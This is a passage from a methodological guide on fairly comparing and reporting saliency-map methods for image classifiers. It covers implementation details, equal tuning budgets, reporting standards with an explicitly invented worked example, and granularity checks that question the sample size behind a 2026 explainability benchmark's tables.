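Programs also differ in which output they explain. The formulas in *SAM* use the logit for plain gradients and SmoothGrad but the probability for Integrated Gradients, while Novello and colleagues use the logit for all their maps. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of the difference between the logits, multiplied by $p(1-p)$. For a plain gradient, this factor is the same for every pixel, so it does not change their order. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path, and a point where $p$ is 0.5 gets 250 times the weight of one where $p$ is 0.999.

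Further differences arise before and after the method runs:

- **Cropping.** *Playing the Network Backward* resizes the Pascal VOC photographs to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224 × 224. For a square photograph, this discards 23% of the area. A program that resizes directly to 224 keeps everything, so the two programs explain different pictures.
- **Enlarging the map.** Libraries place the cells of a 7 × 7 map differently when they enlarge it. If the outermost cells sit exactly on the image border, the centre of the second cell lands on pixel 37. If every cell covers 32 pixels, it lands on about pixel 47. This difference is two thirds of the 15-pixel margin in the pointing game.
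- **Weights.** torchvision, a widely used PyTorch library, offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet50, which come from different training recipes. A script that loads "the pretrained ResNet50" can therefore load a different network after an update.

Some methods need changes to the network itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs. It needs special rules for the attention blocks of a transformer. *Playing the Network Backward* proposes a variant of LRP and tests two ways of handling these blocks on ViT-B/16, with the same settings. The fraction of the map's weight that falls inside the object is 0.711 with the paper's own rule and 0.624 with ordinary gradients in the attention blocks. The best competing method scores 0.644, so the new variant outperforms it only with the paper's own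 rule.

That comparison shows how much an implementation can matter, but it involves a single codebase. None of the three studies runs two libraries' complete versions of one method side by side, so researchers who switch libraries should measure the difference themselves:

1. Pass the same network and the same preprocessed array to both programs.
2. Check that the network's outputs stay the same after each program has made its changes, with dropout off and batch normalization in evaluation mode.
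3. Explain the same class and the same output, logit or probability.
4. For random methods, give both programs the same masks or noise. If this is impossible, compare the difference between the programs with the difference between two seeds of one program.
5. Compare the raw maps first and the enlarged maps second, to find out where a difference arises.
6. Score both sets of maps and compute the paired differences.

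### When only the new method is tuned

In the most common form of unfair comparison, researchers try many settings of their own method but run each competing method once, with its default settings. Using separate test images doesn't make the comparison fair, because even if the new method's score is accurate, only that method was tuned.

*Playing the Network Backward* tunes the methods it compares against as well as its own, using 50 images separate from the 565 test images, and tests each selected setting once. For every method with settings to tune, it selects settings separately for localization and faithfulness. The table shows some of its results on ViT-B/16. "Inside" is the share of the map's weight that falls inside the object, and "removal" is the area under the curve of logits as the first 20% of the pixels are removed, so lower is better. The Routing Game is the paper's new method,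 and AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers.

| Method | Settings tried | Tuned for localization: inside | Removal | Tuned for faithfulness: inside | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing Game | 672 | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.549 | 6.78 |
| LRP-γ | 15 | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.614 | 6.40 |
| AttnLRP | 11 | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.629 | 6.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.517 | 7.02 |

The 95% bootstrap intervals extend about 0.02 on either side for localization and 0.2 for removal, so sampling chance doesn't explain the new method's lead of 0.067 in localization. But the method needs different settings for localization and faithfulness. When tuned for faithfulness, it loses its lead in localization and still has a worse removal score than both LRP rivals. The paper reports both versions and acknowledges that the LRP rules are more faithful.

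Of the 2,021 settings tried across the study's three networks, 1,816 (90%) were for the paper's own methods. Suppose every method has the same average true score across settings, with an SD of 0.05. If tuning always found the best setting, the best of 672 would beat the best of 15 by about 0.07, the size of the reported lead. This overstates the effect, since neighbouring settings give similar scores and 50 images are too few to find the best one reliably, but the number of settings tried could still matter as much as the method.

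The grid should have been wider for the competing methods LRP-γ, AttnLRP and SmoothGrad, because each did best at the end of a range, and a better value may lie beyond it. For LRP-γ, the best setting combined the largest γ and the smallest stabilizer in the grid.

The rule for selecting settings also affects the comparison. It adds up each setting's ranks on three localization scores, so it doesn't always pick the setting that puts the most weight inside the object. On VGG16, LRP-ε scores 0.613 with the setting selected for localization and 0.639 with the one selected for faithfulness, so the Routing Game's lead over it shrinks from 0.072 to 0.046. On ResNet50, the Routing Game scores 0.719 after tuning, compared with 0.711 for LRP-γ, but the Routing Game's default settings give 0.693.

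*Playing the Network Backward* also includes a test designed to favour the rival methods. On photographs from Pascal VOC, it keeps the Routing Game's settings from ImageNet but retunes the rivals. The Routing Game still leads, with 0.459 of the weight inside the object against 0.413 for the best rival, a method for transformers called TIBAV. This is good evidence that the Routing Game's settings are not specific to the 50 tuning images, but weaker evidence about equal budgets, because TIBAV had only one setting and gained nothing from retuning.

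### Three fairer comparisons

| Comparison | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' defaults for every method | Which method works best without tuning? | Defaults may suit another network or score |
| Equal tuning budgets on separate images | Which method works best for someone who tunes? | The ranges and the tuning goal affect the winner |
| Results over a range of settings | Does the ranking depend on the settings? | Unreasonable settings can drag a method down |

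The three comparisons can produce different winners. With its default settings on ViT-B/16, the Routing Game puts 0.509 of the weight inside the object, less than TIBAV (0.615) and LIME (0.535). TIBAV had nothing to tune, and the study ran LIME with one fixed setting. After tuning, the Routing Game scores higher than both. Both results are valid, but the default one is more relevant to a user who has no images for tuning.

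Equal budgets suit most papers that propose a method, because their authors will have tuned it anyway. A sound procedure is:

1. Set aside tuning images from the same collection as the test images.
2. Write down a range for every setting of every method, including the authors' default.
3. Try the default and the same number of random combinations, say 20, for each method. A method with fewer possible settings can simply try them all.
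4. Select the combination with the best mean on the score that the paper will use for its main claim.
5. If the best value lies at the end of a range, extend the range and give every method the same number of extra trials.
6. Run the selected setting and the default on the test images once, and report both.

The budget can be set in trials or in computing time. Novello and colleagues' measurements show that one RISE map takes as long as about 66 Grad-CAM++ maps, so equal computing time would leave RISE with very few trials. Giving every method the same number of trials is fairer to slow methods, but equal time is closer to what a user with one machine can do.

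To compare methods over a range of settings, researchers could run each method with 20 settings that a knowledgeable user might choose. Two methods then form 400 pairs of settings, and researchers can report the share of pairs in which method A has the better mean, along with each method's median and range. An occlusion patch of 5 pixels belongs in a study of sensitivity, but few people would use it to explain a photograph of a large object, so including it here would unfairly lower occlusion's average.

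### A record that lets others repeat the run

*Playing the Network Backward* sets a good example here. It names the weight files, lists every grid, gives the selected settings next to the scores, and publishes code with tests that compare its attention rule with an independent implementation. For the library itself, it refers only to "the library release used for evaluation", where a version number would tell the reader more. A full record for one method could look like this:

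| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Network | torchvision ResNet50, weights IMAGENET1K_V2, name of the weight file, evaluation mode |
| Preprocessing | Shorter side to 256 pixels, bilinear; central 224 × 224; mean and SD used to normalize |
| Output explained | Probability of the predicted class |
| Program | Library, version number, and any changes to its code or to the network |
| Settings | RISE: 8,000 masks, 7 × 7 grid, half of the cells visible, hidden pixels black on the raw scale |
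| After the method | Signs kept, no further smoothing, no rescaling |
| Seeds | Method seed computed from the run number and the image identifier |
| Tuning | Ranges, number of trials, tuning images, score used to select |

The record should include every setting, even those left at their defaults, because a later version of the library may change the defaults. Saved maps and scores for about ten images are also useful, because another group can run those images first and find a wrong baseline or a shifted map within minutes, before spending days on the full comparison.

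## Writing the report and checking a published one

A record of the settings lets others repeat a run, but most readers see only the results table and the sentence explaining it. The first half of this section shows how to write both, using invented scores, and the second half shows how to check a real benchmark using little more than its printed tables.

### A worked report

Suppose a research group compares two saliency methods, A and B, on ResNet50, and both methods draw random masks. Before the run, the group chooses the deletion score, with deleted pixels replaced by the mean colour as the primary setting and by a blurred copy of the image as the alternative. It sets the smallest difference of interest at 0.01. In a pilot, the paired differences have an SD of 0.10, so the group needs 785 images for 80% power and rounds up to 800. It runs each method five times, with fresh masks for every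 image and run, and adds a random pixel order as a third map.

Many papers would print the result like this:

| Method | Deletion |
|---|---|
| **A (ours)** | **0.142 ± 0.0003** |
| B | 0.160 ± 0.0004 |

Such a table shows only that A had the lower mean on the images tested, with the replacement value used, though the accompanying text usually says "A is more faithful than B". The "±" here is the SD over the five runs on the same images, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of images. For new images, the SE of the gap is 0.10/√800, or 0.0035. The gap of 0.018 is about five times that SE, not the 36 times its error that a reader would infer by taking the "±" for the full uncertainty.

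The same scores can fill a more useful pair of tables. The first describes the maps:

| Replacement | Map | Mean | SD over images | Median (quartiles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | A | 0.142 | 0.13 | 0.10 (0.05–0.20) |
| Mean colour | B | 0.160 | 0.14 | 0.12 (0.06–0.22) |
| Mean colour | Random order | 0.251 | 0.17 | 0.22 (0.12–0.35) |
| Blurred copy | A | 0.304 | 0.20 | 0.27 (0.14–0.44) |
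| Blurred copy | B | 0.298 | 0.19 | 0.26 (0.14–0.43) |
| Blurred copy | Random order | 0.372 | 0.21 | 0.35 (0.20–0.52) |

The second compares A with B:

| A minus B (negative favours A) | Mean colour (primary) | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean paired difference | −0.018 | 0.006 |
| 95% interval over images | −0.025 to −0.011 | −0.002 to 0.014 |
| Images won by A / won by B / tied | 472 / 324 / 4 | 385 / 410 / 5 |
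| SD of the mean difference over five method seeds | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |

A note under the tables supplies the rest:

> These are deletion scores, so lower is better. We drew 800 images at random from ImageNet's validation split and measured the probability of the predicted class as we deleted 224 pixels per step. Each image's score is its mean over five runs with fresh masks. We computed the intervals with a paired bootstrap over images. Method B returned a constant map for 6 images, and we gave those the score of a random deletion order.

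The tables support the following conclusion, but not the unqualified "A is more faithful than B": "On new images of this kind, with this ResNet50 and mean-colour replacement, A's deletion score is lower than B's by 0.018 on average (95% interval 0.011 to 0.025), and A scores better on 59% of images; with blurred replacement, we can't tell which method is better." The whole interval for the primary setting is above the 0.01 difference that the group cared about. With blurred replacement, B could be ahead by as much as 0.014, which also exceeds 0.01, so the group can't call the methods tied either.

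Pooling the runs would make the interval too narrow. In the wafer study, treating the 4,000 differences as independent gives an SE of about 0.0016 instead of 0.0035.

### What to state and release

The paper should state:

- the claim, with the network, the collection of images and the settings it covers
- how many images the group used, how it drew them, why that many, and which class the maps explain
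- what every "±" measures, and over how many images, runs or trained models
- the paired difference with its interval for each comparison that the text relies on
- the score of a random map, and the number of failed maps for each method
- how the group chose the settings of each method, including the number of settings it tried
- which comparisons it planned before the run, and how it corrected for the number of comparisons

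Alongside the paper, the group should release the code with its version numbers, and a file with one row for every combination of image, map, replacement value and seed. Each row should give the image's identifier, the target class, the score and a mark if the map failed. In the example, that makes 800 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 24,000 rows, or a couple of megabytes. Anyone can then recompute the intervals or try another paired test. Also storing all 225 points of every curve takes about 22 megabytes and lets others try a coarser step without running the network.

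If a group could release only one item, I would choose the file of image-level scores. Readers can compute most missing statistics from it and count its rows to check the sample size.

### A benchmark with a stated 1,000 images

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, the August 2026 benchmark of 13 methods on eight networks, is a good paper to practise on, partly because it does a lot right. It uses the same images throughout, and where a method has no valid rules for a network, it leaves the cell empty instead of reporting a score from a makeshift version. It corrects its tests for the use of five metrics and states that eight networks are too few to separate methods with adjacent ranks. It also discloses that it used a single seed and did not break the results down by class.

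The benchmark's most flattering scores come from an easy test, the pointing game, in which Grad-CAM scores 1.00 on three networks. The target is the box around the object, and the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point scores about 0.6. The benchmark therefore also measures the share of a map's weight that falls inside the object's exact outline. On this measure, Grad-CAM scores between 0.51 and 0.60 on the same three networks, while a random map would score 0.18.

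A reader can recompute some of the benchmark's statistics from its printed values, and the results match. With 11 methods and eight networks, the formula for the critical difference gives 5.34 places at the 5% level, which matches the printed value. The Friedman statistic for the pointing game, 34.6, implies an average rank correlation between networks of (34.6/10 − 1)/7 = 0.35, and the benchmark reports the same value from a separate calculation.

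### Is the faithfulness correlation noise?

The benchmark's boldest claim about metrics concerns the faithfulness correlation. This metric works like the faithfulness score that Tomsett and colleagues used, but it replaces a random set of 224 pixels at a time instead of a single pixel. It then correlates the drop in the output for each set with the sum of the map's values over that set. A faithful map should have a clearly positive correlation.

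All 90 mean correlations in the benchmark lie between −0.072 and 0.085. The typical SD over images is 0.234, so every mean lies within one SD of zero. The benchmark's conclusion is that the metric behaves like noise and cannot rank the methods.

Whether a mean differs from zero should be judged by its standard error (SE), not by that SD. The SD shows that the score of a single image is unreliable, as also noted in the benchmark. With 1,000 images, the SE is 0.234/√1,000, or 0.0074, so the highest mean is 11 SEs above zero. By my count, 56 of the 90 means are more than 1.96 SEs from zero, where chance alone would produce four or five. If the scores come from 1,000 independent images, most of these correlations are tiny but real.

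The SD over images also depends on how many times the metric repeats its measurement. The correlation between two unrelated quantities over $m$ points has an SD of about $1/\sqrt{m-1}$. The benchmark used 20 repetitions per image to save time, which gives an SD of 0.229, so the random choice of pixels can explain nearly all of the 0.234 SD over images. Quantus, the toolkit it used, defaults to 100 repetitions, which would cut the SD over images to roughly 0.11 without changing what the metric measures.

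Other settings may help explain why the correlations are so small. Blanking 224 scattered pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, may hardly affect the output. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* includes a warning that the metric is likely to be sensitive to the replacement value, the number of pixels and the number of repetitions. The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which ranks strong evidence against the class as important. Its conclusion is rightly limited to the configuration it tested.

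The paper's second argument is a Friedman test over the eight networks, with p = 0.57. This test checks whether the methods keep a consistent order across networks, not whether they differ on any one network. Grad-CAM++ beats VarGrad, a method based on the variance of noisy gradients, by 0.126 on EfficientViT-B1 and loses to it by 0.083 on PVT-v2. With 1,000 images, those gaps would be about 12 and 8 SEs, treating the scores as unpaired. Both gaps could be real, but because they go in opposite directions, they would still bring the two methods' average ranks closer together.

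The Friedman statistic of 8.6 corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.02, so there is no sign that the ranking on one network carries over to another. This is useful to know, but the test covers only eight networks, which is too few to support the benchmark's description of the result as "a genuine null". For another metric, with p = 0.055 after correction, the benchmark rightly calls the result inconclusive because of the same small number of networks.

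### The granularity check

Each image in the pointing game is a hit or a miss, so the hit rate over $n$ images must be a whole number divided by $n$. With 40 images, a printed score of 0.86 is impossible, because 34 hits give 0.85 and 35 give 0.875, which rounds to 0.88. Nick Brown and James Heathers published this check in 2017 for averages in psychology papers and called it GRIM ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"). The R package scrutiny runs it on means, proportions and percentages, as described in the package's *GRIM* guide.

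The check needs the right $n$ and enough decimals. An accuracy computed for each category and then averaged, as in the original pointing game, need not be a multiple of $1/n$. When accuracy is reported to two decimals, every value from 0.00 to 1.00 is possible with 100 or more images.

The software *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) extends the idea to combinations of scores such as accuracy, sensitivity and F1. In one example, a test set of 1,100 cases has a reported accuracy of 0.8464, which 931 correct answers would produce. The software would reject 0.8474, since 932 correct answers give 0.8473 and 933 give 0.8482. In earlier work, Kovács and Fazekas used such checks on more than 100 papers about segmenting blood vessels in retinal images, and found a systematic flaw in how those papers handled the circular field of view. A failed check proves that the described experiment could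 not have produced the scores, provided the description is entered correctly, but scores that pass may still be wrong.

These checks don't work on deletion and insertion scores, which aren't counts, but they do work on the benchmark's pointing-game table. Strictly, the table passes, because 1,000 images can produce any two-decimal score. But the scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 all have even last digits, as noted earlier, and so do those for MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B2, with one exception each. In these five columns, 53 of the 55 scores are even hundredths, as 50 images would give. With 1,000 images, the chance of so few odd digits is about one in 58 billion, after setting aside three perfect scores of 1.00 and allowing for my having picked five of the eight columns.

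A sample of fifty images can't explain every score in those columns, because 0.55 and 0.65 also appear and would need 27.5 and 32.5 hits. The 0.65 belongs to GradientSHAP, a randomized relative of Integrated Gradients, whose row also looks different on the other four metrics. For the seven networks other than ResNet50, 24 of its 28 scores on those metrics end in a zero, as if they came from a run with coarser rounding. The tables have eleven methods that apply to every network, but one figure caption gives the number as ten, so this row may have been added later.

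The faithfulness correlations offer a second, weaker clue. If all the true correlations were zero, the means would scatter around zero by about one SE:

| Source of the scatter | Typical distance of a mean from zero |
|---|---|
| Pure noise, 1,000 images | 0.007 |
| Pure noise, 50 images | 0.033 |
| Printed means, the five networks with even digits | 0.036 |
| Printed means, the other three networks | 0.023 |

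The distances are root mean squares. The printed means for the five networks look just like noise from a sample of about 50 images. If that is what they are, the benchmark's description of this metric as noise is right, but the sample was much smaller than stated.

The scatter could also arise because the methods really differ, as the previous calculation assumed. Another possibility is that the program replaced the same random pixels in every image, since the benchmark fixed the seed of its metrics at 0. If it did, the errors would not average out properly, and a correlation of only 0.017 between the errors on different images would be enough to produce the overall scatter with all 1,000 images. Neither explanation accounts for the even digits.

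This arithmetic raises a question but doesn't prove an error. Someone may have rounded the scores to steps of 0.02 or left results from a small trial run in the table. According to the benchmark, its raw outputs have been released, and they should settle the question. A reader can count the images behind one of these cells, or multiply its unrounded hit rate by 1,000 and by 50 and check whether each product is a whole number.

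The number of images matters more for some conclusions than for others. Grad-CAM's hit rate falls from 0.98 on ResNet50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, and a drop that large would be convincing even if the second figure came from 50 images. The benchmark also emphasizes that 0.55 is below the 0.61 measured for random points. That gap of 0.06 is nearly four times the SE of Grad-CAM's score with 1,000 images, but less than one SE with 50.

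### A different backend and one extreme image

The benchmark also reports max-sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly (lower is better). For Grad-CAM on the transformer ViT-B/16, the main table gives 1.94, but a rerun on 100 images, with a short reimplementation in place of the usual library, gives 0.27. The lower value would move Grad-CAM from ninth to third of the 13 methods on that network.

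The benchmark reports the sevenfold difference and attributes it to the choice of program and target layer. However, it describes the layer in the same words for both runs, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from each. Anyone citing Grad-CAM's stability on this network should name the program along with the number.

In the rerun, one image dominated the mean max-sensitivity for Grad-CAM++ on EfficientViT-B1. It scored about 23,000, which raised the mean to 276, while the median was 0.71. The benchmark reports both statistics and recommends the median for such cells.

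The printed mean almost certainly leaves out the failed maps. Grad-CAM++ failed on 16 of the 100 images in this cell, returning constant maps. A score of 23,000 would add 230 to a mean over all 100 images but 274 to a mean over the remaining 84, which fits the printed 276.
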